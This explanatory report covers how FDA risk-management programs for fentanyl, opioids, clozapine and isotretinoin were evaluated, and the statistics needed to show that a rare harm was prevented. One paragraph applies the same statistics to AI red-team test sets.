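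Other figures from these years are less reliable than they look. The manufacturers' data covered 291 deaths associated with TIRF drugs, of which "as many as 57 percent" may have involved off-label use. A note in the HHS Office of Inspector General's review shows that only about 4% were known to involve off-label use, and in more than 53% nobody knew why the patient was taking the drug. The FDA also calculated that abuse, adjusted for the number of prescriptions, had risen since the program began. It later realized these numbers were inflated, although the inspector general wrote that this did not change the truth of the FDA's conclusions at the time.

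### What the Medicare records showed

The claims figures show that the program was falling far short of its goal, but not whether it helped, which depends on how many non-tolerant patients would have received the drugs without it. Fleischman, Auth and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program*, tried to find out whether it helped by using prescription records from Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older and disabled people. The researchers, one of whom worked at the FDA, used an interrupted time series. They projected the trend from before March 2012, when the program took full effect, and compared that projection with what happened afterward, through 2014.

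The best evidence that the program achieved something is a fall in the share of first TIRF prescriptions that went to patients without known tolerance. This share was about 30% before the program, dropped by 22.5% (about six percentage points) when the program started in March 2012, and then continued to fall by about 2% a month. Opioid prescribing as a whole did not drop suddenly that month, so a general change in medicine is less likely to have been responsible.

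The Medicare finding does not contradict the manufacturers' figures. The Medicare researchers counted patients as tolerant if their average dose was high enough over any of several periods, from the previous week to the previous 90 days. The manufacturers used a stricter test, requiring at least seven continuous days of sufficient dose immediately before the TIRF prescription. The studies also covered different patients and years. And the program could have reduced dangerous prescribing but still left too much of it to justify keeping the drugs on sale.

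The study's other findings were less encouraging. Total TIRF prescribing fell by 27% at first, but began to rise about a year later and was close to its old level by the end of 2014. The initial drop was as large among patients with cancer as among those without, so the program seems to have kept the drugs from the people they were meant for as much as from others. Patients with no cancer diagnosis that year received 72% of all TIRF prescriptions in the study, and the program did not clearly change that share. The study measured prescriptions, not overdoses, so whether fewer people died remains unknown.

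The prescription records the researchers used went back to 2010, and their study appeared in March 2019. Someone could have done much of this comparison years earlier. After the 48-month report, the FDA asked the manufacturers to compare patients' tolerance before and after the program began, but the program's original design didn't include that comparison.

The program had no baseline for another of its aims, preventing unsafe switches between TIRF products. These products are not interchangeable, and a patient who switches between them at the wrong dose can die. The manufacturers reported only on whether prescribers knew of the danger. Later data showed that about 17% of patients had switched products, but not whether the switches were done properly or had been more common before the program. In 2018 the FDA's advisers concluded that dose conversions were infrequent and needed no further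 study, and the agency dropped the aim. The HHS Office of Inspector General still considered dose conversions a risk and recommended monitoring them.

### How long it took to change the fentanyl program

In March 2019 the FDA announced it would require major changes, and it approved them on December 23, 2020. The changes required prescribers to document the patient's tolerance with every outpatient prescription, pharmacies to check for changes in that tolerance, and every outpatient to join a registry. The FDA told the manufacturers it wanted the registry because their data had been inadequate. Scott Gottlieb, who led the agency in March 2019, said there "may be a disconnect between prescriber knowledge and prescriber behavior."

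These changes made the patient the subject of the check again, as before the FDA reworded the form. They came five years after the first claims analysis. Psychiatric News' *Study Finds REMS Program for Fentanyl Formulation Inadequate* quotes William Fleischman, who led the Medicare study, as saying that the data behind the changes had been available for several years. He wanted regulators to monitor such programs in real time and intervene aggressively.

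The new goals were also narrower. They dropped the statement that only "appropriate patients" should receive the drugs, which had covered the restriction to cancer pain. The FDA explained that it had meant the program to ensure that patients were opioid-tolerant, not necessarily to prevent off-label prescribing, which it has no authority to stop. The inspector general worried that doctors might take the new wording as permission to prescribe the drugs for other kinds of pain.

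### Training for long-acting opioids

Long-acting opioids, such as extended-release oxycodone and morphine, treat pain severe enough to need daily, round-the-clock medicine. Far more patients take them than take TIRF drugs, and in 2012 the FDA chose a much lighter program for them. Manufacturers had to pay for courses on safe prescribing, which accredited education providers designed around an FDA outline, but doctors did not have to take them. Even so, the program aimed to reduce addiction, unintentional overdose and death from inappropriate prescribing, misuse and abuse, while keeping the drugs available to patients in pain.

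The FDA set targets for the number of prescribers trained, and the manufacturers never reached half of any of them.

| Report | Prescribers trained | Target | Share of target reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36-month | 37,512 | 80,000 | 47% |
| 48-month | 66,881 | 160,000 | 42% |
| 60-month | 88,316 | 192,000 | 46% |

The last target was for the courses to reach 60% of the estimated 320,000 doctors and others who prescribed these drugs, but they had reached about 28%. The manufacturers blamed competition from other opioid courses and said prescribers could not tell which courses belonged to the program. They also said many people who took a course skipped the evaluation at the end.

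Heyward, Olson and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of Extended-Release/Long-Acting Opioid Prescribing REMS Program*, reviewed 9,739 pages of FDA documents, again obtained through a Freedom of Information Act request. Audits had found that the courses followed the FDA's outline closely, and that when courses fell short, it was mainly by failing to disclose or resolve financial conflicts of interest. Apart from the low enrollment, then, the evidence on implementation was good.

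The evidence on prescribers' knowledge was worse. Prescribers who had completed a course scored about 85% on a survey, compared with 80% for a group that was supposed to be untrained. But nobody had tested the trained prescribers beforehand, and people who volunteer for a course may know more to begin with, so the comparison could make the courses look better than they were. It could also make them look worse, because in the 48-month survey a third of the "untrained" group said they had taken the program's training. The FDA told the manufacturers to stop the survey.

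In their 48-month report, the manufacturers also reported that fatal overdoses involving long-acting opioids had declined in Florida, Oregon and Washington, and that national insurance data showed declines too. But the FDA's reviewers had already found that prescribing and harm were both falling before the program began, so the later declines could not be credited to the training without some way to separate its effect from the existing trend. Many other efforts to reduce opioid misuse were under way at the same time, including new prescribing standards and state databases that let doctors see a patient's other prescriptions.

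The manufacturers' case looks especially weak when the two kinds of opioid are compared. In an analysis for the 60-month report, prescriptions for long-acting opioids had fallen by 6.9% since before the program, while prescriptions for immediate-release opioids, which had no such program at the time, had fallen by 15.6%. Other policies may have affected the two kinds of drug differently, so this does not prove that the training was useless. But crediting the training with the smaller fall would require explaining why prescriptions fell more without it.

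In this case the FDA did have baseline figures for harm in the whole population, but it could not connect the harm to the training. The claims databases did not show which doctors had taken a course, so nobody could check whether those doctors changed their prescribing more than others did, or whether fewer of their patients overdosed. In its review of the 36-month report, the FDA asked the manufacturers to explore studies that would make this comparison, but the studies had not been done by the 60-month report in 2017. The agency was hardly closer to judging whether the program worked than it had been when The Pink Sheet reported on it in 2016.

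### Pooled data, late reviews and marketing

Both programs were shared systems, run jointly by several manufacturers so that doctors and pharmacists didn't have to follow separate rules for each brand. Sharing a program also meant that the companies pooled their data, which could hide a problem with a single product. From the 60-month fentanyl report, the FDA could see that off-label prescribing was a problem but not whether one product was responsible, so it had to ask for separate figures in the following year's report.

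There was reason to suspect Subsys, a fentanyl spray that goes under the tongue and came onto the market in 2012. The rise in TIRF prescribing in the Medicare study coincided with a sharp rise in prescriptions for Subsys, which became the most commonly prescribed drug in the class. The Pink Sheet's *Subsys Makes A Bad Impression On FDA REMS Panel Members* reports that Subsys prescriptions were jumping while those for other fentanyl products fell.

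Marketing is one possible explanation. In May 2019 a federal jury found executives of the company that made Subsys guilty of bribing doctors and other practitioners to prescribe it off-label. Fleischman and colleagues also cite reports that the company helped prescribers and patients meet the program's requirements. If so, enrollment did not hinder the sales campaign, and each enrollment would have counted as evidence that the program was running properly. The number of TIRF prescribers stayed low even as prescriptions recovered, so a smaller group of doctors was writing more prescriptions each.

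With long-acting opioids, too, the companies that paid for the training profited from sales. The FDA told the inspector general that opioid manufacturers had made a good-faith effort to meet the requirements. But state court settlements had held some of them accountable for deceptive marketing going back to the mid-1990s. The inspector general thought such marketing could undermine the training, though nobody measured the effect, and recommended that reviews of these programs include information from the FDA office that monitors drug promotion.

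Late reviews added to the delay. By this time the FDA had extended its target for reviewing each report from 60 days to six months, and it took more than a year to respond to the 36-month report on long-acting opioids. In July 2016 it told the manufacturers that they needed different data and new methods, but their 48-month report was due five weeks later, and they submitted it with the same methods. The FDA was late reviewing that report too, and held its comments until it had reviewed the next one. As a result, the manufacturers could not fix the problems in the 48-month report until the 72-month report.

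Faster reviews would have helped but not solved the problem. When the FDA reviewed the fentanyl reports, it repeatedly identified the right questions, and it usually responded by asking for more data. The HHS Office of Inspector General attributes this to the agency's deliberate approach to decisions, which relies on scientifically robust evidence. That standard makes sense for approving a drug, because a drug without good evidence stays off the market. But these drugs were already on sale, so waiting for better evidence left an unproven safeguard in place.

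Acting on poor data could also have done harm, since tighter rules might have cut off cancer patients who needed the drugs. The Medicare study suggests that the original rules had already cut off some. But the FDA had approved both programs because it considered them necessary for safe use. By September 2019 it had not found that any manufacturer had violated either one. It told the inspector general that a program may miss its goals through no fault of the manufacturer, and that it would generally modify the program in such cases.

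### From reducing harm to educating prescribers

In its review of the 60-month report on long-acting opioids, the FDA changed the purpose of the companies' data on misuse, addiction, overdose and death. It wrote that the data were meant to track trends, "not to assess the impact of the REMS." It also asked the manufacturers to stop the studies that compared safety before and after the program, or between long-acting and immediate-release drugs. Heyward and colleagues concluded that the agency had in effect stopped assessing whether the program reduced harm.

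In September 2018 the FDA changed the program's goal from reducing serious harm from these drugs to educating prescribers and other health care providers, such as pharmacists and nurses, about treating and monitoring patients with pain. It also extended the program to immediate-release opioids for outpatients, which brought the number of products covered to 347, according to the Pink Sheet's *Opioid REMS Increases Nearly Six-Fold As US FDA Adds Immediate-Release Products*.

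The new goal is reasonable in that opioid deaths depend on many things a training course cannot control, including the supply of illegal fentanyl, and a program should not fail because of them. Manufacturers can also measure education much more easily than deaths. But the FDA required the program because of addiction, overdose and death, not because doctors lacked education. The fentanyl program had just shown that well-informed prescribers can still give a dangerous drug to the wrong patients. The opioid program could therefore meet its new goal without preventing any overdoses.

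The FDA kept the training voluntary even though its own advisers voted almost unanimously in May 2016 to make it mandatory. It cited the burden on the health care system and the risk that patients would lose access to pain medicine. When the inspector general repeated the recommendation in 2020, the agency replied that a mandate would require a restrictive system like the one for TIRF drugs, but on a much larger scale. If some doctors chose not to enroll, their patients might have trouble getting treatment. The Pink Sheet's *Opioids May All Require Mandatory Education As US FDA Expands REMS* also attributes the FDA's hesitation to the logistics of such a large program.

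The fentanyl program had enrolled about 8,000 prescribers after five years, while a training mandate for long-acting opioids alone would have had to cover an estimated 320,000. The inspector general suggested ways to make a mandate less burdensome, such as accepting the opioid courses that most states already required for a medical license. But neither side could say how many overdoses a mandate would prevent, because nobody had found out whether the voluntary courses prevented any.

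### Where the programs stand in 2026

Congress has since required much of the training through a separate law, passed for 2023. Practitioners must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration to prescribe opioids and other controlled drugs, and the law requires those who register or renew to have completed at least eight hours of training on substance use disorders and related topics. According to the FDA's *Opioid Analgesic Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*, the program's courses can count toward the eight hours, but the program still does not require anyone to take them. The mandate may improve prescribing, but because it covers nearly everyone, it also leaves fewer untrained prescribers to compare with the trained ones.

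The opioid program remains in force. Since March 2025, manufacturers have had to supply pharmacies, on request, with prepaid envelopes for patients to mail back unused pills. The FDA (2026) updated its outline for the training courses in March 2026 and says there that the program aims to mitigate the risks of addiction, abuse and misuse. It also reports that prescription-type opioids were involved in 7,989 overdose deaths in 2024, about 10% of all fatal drug poisonings, and that many of these deaths also involved illegally made fentanyl. It is impossible to tell from these totals what the training contributed.

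Better evidence about the drugs has come from outside the programs. In July 2025 the FDA (2025) required new label information on long-term opioid use, after its advisers discussed two observational studies of addiction, misuse and overdose among patients on long-term treatment. Such studies can show how dangerous the drugs are, but not whether educating prescribers makes their use safer.

The fentanyl program has almost no patients left. Manufacturers stopped making all TIRF drugs on September 30, 2024, though the FDA had not asked them to. Fewer than 150 people were still taking the drugs that month, according to the FDA's *Transmucosal Immediate-Release Fentanyl (TIRF) Medicines* (2024), and the program closed to new patients, prescribers and pharmacies. Every company that holds an approval for one of the drugs must still follow the program's rules, according to Pharma Now's *TIRF Manufacturers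 Discontinue All Products as REMS Obligations Remain Fully Active* (May 2026). The stricter version of the program, with tolerance checks and a patient registry, had been in place for less than four years when production ended.

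## What did the more rigorous drug program evaluations do differently?

The FDA's re-evaluation of clozapine, an antipsychotic that can destroy infection-fighting white blood cells, relied mainly on evidence from outside the drug's safety program. The agency checked the program's reports against hospital, insurance and laboratory records, and it considered how the program burdened patients who needed the drug. In June 2025 it removed the program because it no longer thought that doctors and pharmacists needed a restricted distribution system to ensure that patients got their blood tests. Clozapine was no safer than before, and the FDA still advises the same tests.

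### Why clozapine had a program

Clozapine is the only drug approved for schizophrenia that other antipsychotics have failed to control. In the trial behind its US approval, 30% of such patients responded to clozapine within six weeks, compared with 4% on another antipsychotic. But clozapine can cause severe neutropenia, the danger that led to the program. Neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight bacteria, fall below 500 per microliter of blood, and an ordinary infection can then kill the patient. Regular blood tests can detect the fall early enough for a doctor to stop the drug or treat the patient.

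After clozapine was approved in 1989, patients could get it only if they had regular blood tests. The schedule eventually became weekly for six months, every two weeks for the next six, and monthly after that. In September 2015 the FDA replaced the manufacturers' six separate programs with a single REMS. Doctors and pharmacies had to be certified, patients had to enroll, and pharmacists had to confirm through a central system that each patient's blood count was recent and acceptable.

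The new system never worked as designed. FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Clozapine Products* (2024), a briefing document for its advisers, describes website faults, trouble transferring data from the old programs and long phone waits. In August 2016 the manufacturers estimated that 52% of patients would be refused the drug if the system required a current test result. Many of those patients had probably been tested, but nobody had entered the result. The FDA chose not to enforce that rule. After a relaunch in November 2021 disrupted treatment again, the agency stopped enforcing the other main rules too. By 2024 roughly a quarter to a third of patients were getting clozapine outside the program.

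The manufacturers had submitted seven assessment reports by then, but neither they nor the FDA could tell from the reports how much the program had reduced the risk.

### A different set of questions

The FDA therefore set out to answer three questions, which the FDA (2025) listed when it explained the removal:

- Had the risk of severe neutropenia changed since 1989?
- Did health professionals now know more about the risk and the need for testing?
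- How consistently were they testing their patients?

The FDA looked at whether the problems that had justified the clozapine safety program in 1989 still existed. At that time, psychiatrists did not routinely monitor blood counts, and clozapine was the first antipsychotic that required it. The FDA could not work out how many cases the program had prevented, since it did not know which patients were in the program and which were not.

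The best evidence on the first question came from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs its own hospitals and clinics and so has nearly complete test results. Researchers followed 6,488 patients who started clozapine between 1999 and 2023, and 32 developed severe neutropenia during their first continuous course of treatment. That number fell to 25 after the researchers read the medical charts and excluded cases linked to cancer or probable laboratory errors. About 0.4% of patients developed it within a year, compared with the 1.3% estimated on the 1989 label. Two deaths were likely due to it.

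The FDA did not conclude that the drug had become less dangerous. VA patients were mostly men, and their doctors may have tested more often than other doctors and stopped the drug sooner. The 0.4% rate also comes from patients who were being monitored, so it cannot show what would happen without monitoring.

Researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital used insurance claims to compare 16,873 people starting clozapine with the same number of similar people starting olanzapine, another antipsychotic. In the first six months, the rate of hospital stays mainly for neutropenia was 2.2 per 1,000 person-years on clozapine and 0.2 on olanzapine. The risk was clearly higher on clozapine, but there were too few cases to estimate the difference precisely (the data were consistent with a risk anywhere from about 1.6 to 94 times as high). Because everyone on clozapine was supposed to be in the program,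 this comparison measures the danger of the drug, not the effect of the program.

The evidence on knowledge was mostly reassuring. In 2024, certified prescribers answered 93% of survey questions about the risk correctly. Since these prescribers had to pass a test on it, the FDA also looked at what other doctors would learn. Six of nine schizophrenia treatment guidelines discussed neutropenia and the need for monitoring, as did the standard reference tools that doctors consult. VA records showed that some doctors stopped clozapine even for mild neutropenia, which is more cautious than the label. But in a survey of 164 psychiatry residents, only 18% felt very comfortable starting a patient on clozapine.

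### Why the program's own records were misleading

The answer to the third question depended heavily on whose records the FDA used. Doctors in the program filled in a monthly form for each patient, and these forms suggested that nearly everyone was getting the tests. Insurance claims suggested that fewer patients were getting them. Some of these claims came from Sentinel, the FDA's system for studying drug safety in insurance and medical records.

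| Records | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Program forms | Patients with a form who had the recommended number of tests | Over 90% |
| Brigham claims | Typical tests per month in the first six months (about 4 expected) | 2.1 |
| Sentinel claims | The same, for patients with no clozapine in the previous six months | 3.1 to 3.8 |
| Sentinel claims | Treatment episodes with tests never more than 10 days apart in the first six months | 7% to 10% |
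| Sentinel claims | Treatment episodes with tests never more than 33 days apart in the first six months | 36% to 41% |

The forms covered only patients whose doctors sent them in, and doctors who keep up with the paperwork are probably more likely to keep up with the tests. The claims, by contrast, understate testing. They miss tests that a hospital bills as part of a package, and the strict measure counts a single late test as failure for the whole six months. The true level of testing was probably between the two, but it was well below what the forms showed. After the first six months, when the schedule is less demanding, the typical number of tests was much closer to the recommended number.

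The program's count of neutropenia cases was even less reliable. Each of its first five reports recorded between 94 and 241 patients with severe neutropenia, but the report after the 2021 relaunch recorded 5,467. Many of the new cases were typing errors, because the new form required the full cell count and some people entered it in thousands. A healthy 8,000 became an apparently life-threatening 8. The same mistakes got into the FDA's national database of side effects, where FDA staff later found 2,512 reports that were probably wrong. By August 2024 the manufacturers had corrected or withdrawn only 380 of them.

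The program also did not find out what happened to most of the patients who were harmed. In its last two reports, doctors had indicated harm from neutropenia in 319 and 390 patients, and the program had outcomes for seven of them.

The Sentinel figures also give a rough idea of what enforcement achieved. Between 2010 and September 2015, when the older programs were in force, 16% of treatment episodes had no recorded test in the first six months. The share rose to 20% from late 2015 to 2019, and to 22% from 2020 to April 2023, when the FDA had relaxed or suspended most of the rules. If enforcement had been the main reason doctors tested, the rise should have been larger. But the periods also differed in other ways. The pandemic kept patients away from clinics, and the mix of insurers changed a lot, which could affect how many tests appear in the claims.

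### What the program cost patients

A safeguard that withholds a drug can harm people who would have benefited from it. *Psychiatric News' FDA Panel Votes Overwhelmingly to Abolish Clozapine REMS (2024)* reports that dozens of patients and caregivers told the FDA's advisers about relapses, self-harm and suicide after a pharmacy refused to refill clozapine. Often the patient had done the blood test and the problem was a missing form or an error in the system. Clinicians said pharmacists kept refusing the drug even after the FDA relaxed the rules.

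In a two-year trial of 956 people at high risk of suicide, 24% of those on clozapine attempted suicide or were hospitalized because of imminent risk, compared with 32% of those on olanzapine, a difference of about 80 people per 1,000. In the VA study, about 4 in 1,000 patients developed severe neutropenia in their first year, and most of them survived. These figures describe different patients and different harms, so one cannot simply subtract them. But they suggest that for a high-risk patient, going without clozapine could easily be more dangerous than taking it with imperfect monitoring.

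The number of people who went without clozapine because of the program is much harder to estimate. About 148,000 Americans received the drug from outpatient pharmacies in 2023, out of an estimated 814,000 to 1.2 million with treatment-resistant schizophrenia. The program cannot explain all of that gap. Clozapine can also cause seizures, heart inflammation and dangerous bowel obstruction, which deter many doctors and patients, and psychiatric care is hard to get.

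The FDA estimated in its briefing document that full enforcement could have delayed or stopped treatment for over 45,000 patients a year. In a correction, the FDA (2024) withdrew that figure and reported instead that 64,208 patients had received clozapine over the last two reporting periods through exceptions that let pharmacists dispense it when some condition was unmet. This count shows how often the program would have blocked a prescription without the exceptions, but not how many patients would have relapsed.

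Surveys of doctors were not much help, because they left out those most likely to have been deterred. The Brigham researchers surveyed physicians who had prescribed clozapine in 2021 or 2022, and 196 replied. Although 60% reported frequent delays due to the required blood tests, 68% said the positives of the testing requirements outweighed the negatives. The FDA acknowledged that excluding doctors who had given up on clozapine because of the paperwork may have made the program look more popular than it was.

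Pink Sheet's *Beyond The REMS* reports that advisers and patient advocates thought the FDA and the manufacturers should also have surveyed doctors who did not prescribe clozapine and patients who did not take it. The criticism is fair and applies to any safeguard that restricts access. People inside a program can describe its inconvenience, but the program does the most harm to people who never got in. The claims studies also left these people out, because they covered only people who had received the drug.

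### The votes and the removal

On November 19, 2024, the FDA asked its advisers to vote on two questions. The first was whether safe use required doctors to document blood counts, and pharmacies to verify them, through the program. The second was whether the program needed to educate health care providers about neutropenia and testing. The advisers voted no on both, 14 to 1.

The advisers who voted to drop the documentation were not voting to stop the tests. According to FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2024), most thought that doctors would carry on testing without the program, as they do for other risky drugs. Others expected some lapses but considered them less dangerous than leaving schizophrenia untreated. The one adviser who voted to keep the documentation wanted it only for the first 18 weeks, when the risk is highest, and with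 a way for pharmacies to make exceptions. That was a reasonable compromise, since it would have kept the restriction when it could prevent the most harm. Several advisers also noted that the studies contained little information about nurse practitioners and physician assistants who prescribe the drug.

In February 2025 the FDA announced that it no longer expected anyone to take part in the program. Psychiatric News' *FDA Announces Elimination of Clozapine REMS* (2025) reports that the FDA still considered severe neutropenia a risk, but concluded that the drug's benefits would outweigh that risk without the program. The formal removal took effect on June 13, 2025. The label keeps its boxed warning, the FDA's most prominent kind, and patients now get a medication guide. Doctors should still test patients on the same schedule, but a pharmacist no longer has to see the result.

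The FDA expects that removing the clozapine safety program in June 2025 will improve access. VA and insurance records could show whether more patients start the drug, whether doctors test blood less often, and whether more people develop severe neutropenia. Comparing the months just before and after the removal would probably understate the program's effects, because the FDA had not enforced the main rules since 2021. The years when the FDA enforced those rules would be a better baseline.

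### Evidence that the blood tests saved lives

Clozapine also provides some of the better evidence that a drug safeguard has prevented deaths. By the end of 1986, before monitoring was widespread, companies and doctors had reported 112 cases of severe neutropenia worldwide, and 35% of the patients had died. By August 1997, with weekly testing in place, there had been 585 cases and about 3% had died.

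This is a before-and-after comparison without a control group, and regular testing would lower the percentage of cases that end in death even if it saved nobody. Testing finds patients whose counts drop and recover without any symptoms, and they add to the cases but not to the deaths. But this would explain the whole fall only if there had been about ten unreported survivors for every reported case before 1987. Better treatment of infections probably accounts for some of the improvement too. Testing probably still saved lives, especially since it lets doctors stop the drug before the patient gets an infection.

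Good records also allowed the FDA to relax the testing in stages. In 1997 the manufacturer, Novartis, analyzed 96,821 American patients from the registry the original program had created. The rate of severe neutropenia was 8.6 cases per 1,000 person-years in the first six months, and 0.7 between six months and two years. The company estimated that if all testing stopped after six months, the rate would be 3.6, similar to the rates for two other drugs with no mandatory testing. The FDA's advisers recommended making the tests optional after a year. The FDA acted more cautiously, and in 1998 it reduced testing from weekly to every two weeks after six months. In 2005 it allowed a test every four weeks after a year of normal results.

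The evidence for blood testing is much stronger than the evidence for the REMS that was supposed to enforce it. The original program may well have been necessary in 1989, when psychiatrists had no habit of checking blood counts. By 2024 many had learned to, perhaps partly because the program had required it for 35 years. A safeguard can become unnecessary because it worked, and data from its final years will then make it look as if it never had much effect.

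### Isotretinoin's missing baseline

In the evaluation of isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, the FDA and the manufacturers lacked baseline data on the drug's use, so a simple count of pregnancies was very hard to interpret.

Suppose that 100,000 women took the drug in the year before a new version of the program, and 300 became pregnant. The next year, 50,000 took it and 150 became pregnant. The number of pregnancies halved, but each woman's risk stayed at 0.3%. The program may have prevented harm by discouraging prescriptions, including to women who badly needed the drug, or doctors may have switched to another treatment for unrelated reasons. Without records of how many women took the drug, evaluators cannot tell that the risk per patient is unchanged.

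Comparing one version of the program with the next can also mislead, because a new version can change how many pregnancies get reported. A stricter isotretinoin program, with more pregnancy tests and a better registry, could record more pregnancies while preventing some. When clozapine's program was relaunched, a change to a form produced thousands of false cases. Even a perfect comparison would show only whether the newer version was better than the older one, not whether either was better than a label with a strong warning.

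The most useful comparison for patients in the program would be women who took isotretinoin with the same warning but without the restrictions. Once the restrictions cover every patient in the country, that group no longer exists, so someone has to collect the data beforehand. Women taking other acne drugs would be a poor substitute. They have less reason to avoid pregnancy, so a lower pregnancy rate among isotretinoin patients could be due to the warning on the label rather than to the program.

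### Planning the evaluation before launch

The FDA's REMS logic model is meant to get companies to do this kind of planning. The agency published it as draft guidance in May 2024, and it was still a draft in June 2026. The model divides a program into design, implementation and evaluation, and the FDA asks the company to explain how each step is supposed to lead to the next.

In the design phase, the company describes the risk and identifies the "care gap", the difference between the care patients need to be safe and the care they are likely to get. It then decides how early the program can intervene. An isotretinoin program would aim to prevent the harm altogether by keeping the drug away from pregnant patients, while a clozapine program could only detect the harm early enough to stop it getting worse.

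The company also has to say in advance what would count as success. It picks a main measure, called a key performance indicator, and sets a baseline or a target for it. The FDA likens this measure to the primary endpoint of a clinical trial. If the program starts on the day the drug goes on sale, there is no earlier period to compare with, so the FDA suggests estimating a baseline from clinical trials, published studies or similar drugs.

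*Putting the Pieces Together* (Robottom and Sammarco, 2024), an FDA training webinar, took an invented Drug X through the whole process. Drug X treats a rare neurological condition, but 25% of patients in its trials developed damaged heart valves. Heart ultrasounds can detect the damage early enough to stop the drug. The care gap is that the neurologists who would prescribe Drug X do not usually order these scans.

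The program requires each patient to have a heart scan every six months. The doctor submits a form, and the pharmacy can dispense the drug only if the form is complete. The company counts the forms, patients and refused prescriptions, but these counts are all implementation evidence. The main measure of success is that more than 99% of all treated patients get their heart scans on time. The company also checks whether valve damage is no more common than it was in the trials.

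There are four possible results:

| | Little harm to patients | Worrying harm to patients |
|---|---|---|
| Target met | Keep the program, but check whether something else explains the result | Patients get the scans but still come to harm, so rethink the program and how it measures harm |
| Target missed | Something else may be protecting patients, the program may be broken, or the target may be wrong | Re-examine the whole program |

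Clozapine belongs in the bottom-left box. Patients were getting fewer tests than the label recommended, but the FDA's studies found very few deaths. The FDA couldn't tell from the model which of the three explanations in that box was correct, so it used its judgment and decided that medical training, guidelines and ordinary practice were now protecting patients well enough.

Two details of the Drug X example would have improved the earlier evaluations. First, the target covers all treated patients, so a company could not meet it by reporting only on patients whose doctors return the forms. Second, the target is a number fixed before launch, so nobody can decide afterwards that a disappointing result was good enough. If clozapine's REMS had started with a 99% target and a way to check it against insurance claims, its problems would have been obvious within a year or two.

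The example is weaker evidence of whether the program reduces harm. If patients in the trials were already getting regular scans, matching the trial's rate of valve damage would show that ordinary clinics were as careful as the trial, but not that the program did better than a label telling neurologists to order scans. Scanning more patients also finds more damage, so a program that works well could appear to have a higher rate than one that hardly scans anyone. The FDA's guidance suggests comparing the rate of harm with another group's, but Drug X has no such group, and with a rare disease there may be too few patients to form one.

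## How much evidence does it take to show that a rare harm was prevented?

To show reliably that a program halved a rare harm, evaluators need about 68 cases of it, roughly 45 from before the program and 23 from after. To show with 95% confidence that a safeguard fails less than once in 10,000 uses, they need about 30,000 uses without a failure. Both figures assume favorable conditions, in which the cases are independent, nothing else is changing and nobody is trying to defeat the safeguard.

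### What a clean record shows

If a safeguard passes 300 tests in a row, we can rule out a high failure rate. It may still fail sometimes, because a safeguard with a low failure rate will often pass 300 tests by luck.

Call the failure rate p. If the tests are independent, so that the result of one does not change the chances in another, the chance of passing a single test is 1 − p and the chance of passing n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any failure rate that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out is the one for which

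(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n.

Under the rule of three, if n tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 300 tests with no failures, the bound is about 1%. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests with no failures, or about 47,000 if one test fails.

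Drug regulators use the same reasoning. According to FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995), if 100 patients take a drug for a year without a serious side effect, the true yearly rate is probably no higher than 3%. FDA expects about 1,500 people to take a typical long-term drug before approval. If none of them suffers a particular harm, the true rate is probably no higher than 1 in 500, which would still allow 2,000 injuries among a million users. FDA does not expect these trials to characterize harms that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients.

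The rule also assumes that the tests are independent. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to a set of 520 harmful prompts for testing AI models. If a model gives no harmful answers, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. But test writers often produce many prompts by rewording a few, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ measures how closely their results agree. With 25 prompts per family and a ρ of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 520 prompts then count as about 153 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 2%.

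Finally, a clean record means little if nobody looked properly, as when the fentanyl manufacturers searched the wrong records for prescribing violations.

### How many cases a comparison needs

The rule of three limits how often a safeguard fails, but to show that the safeguard prevented harm, evaluators still need a comparison.

Suppose evaluators count cases over two equal periods, before and after a program starts, with the same number of patients in each. If the program does nothing, each case is equally likely to fall in either period. If the program halves the rate, there are on average two cases before for every one after, so each case has a two-thirds chance of falling in the first period. Telling whether the program halved the rate is then like telling a fair coin from one that lands heads two-thirds of the time. *Frequentist Evaluation of Intervals Estimated for a Binomial Parameter*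 (2009) traces tests based on this idea to 1940.

Evaluators usually accept a 5% risk of seeing an effect that isn't there (the 5% level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). Out of n cases, the number that fall before the program will vary by luck, and the standard deviation measures the typical size of that variation:

- If the program does nothing, the average is n/2 and the standard deviation is 0.5√n.
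- If the program halves the rate, the average is 2n/3 and the standard deviation is about 0.47√n.

The two averages are n/6 apart. To meet the 5% level, a result has to be 1.96 standard deviations away from n/2. To give 80% power, the average under a true halving has to be another 0.84 standard deviations beyond that threshold. So

n/6 = (1.96 × 0.5√n) + (0.84 × 0.47√n) ≈ 1.375√n

This makes √n about 8.25 and n about 68.

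A drug that injures 1 in 1,000 patients a year and has 10,000 patients causes about 10 injuries a year. To collect 45 injuries, evaluators need four and a half years of data from before the program, and then another four and a half years from after it.

The number of cases depends heavily on how well the safeguard works:

| True reduction in harm | Cases needed in all | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
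|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| 50% | 68 | 45 | 23 |
| 15% | 1,220 | 660 | 560 |

The total for a 15% reduction comes from *A prospective randomised cross-over study of the effect of insulin analogues* (Kristensen, Pedersen-Bjergaard and colleagues, 2012), the plan for a trial of whether newer insulins cause fewer episodes of dangerously low blood sugar. The researchers made such a large total feasible by recruiting only patients with at least two such episodes in the previous year. Evaluators of a drug program could similarly concentrate on the patients at highest risk, such as people in their first six months on clozapine.

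Even a perfect safeguard can't be shown to reduce a harm that has never happened, because the count can't fall below zero. If five patients were injured before a program and none after, chance alone would still produce a split this uneven about 6% of the time, which just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

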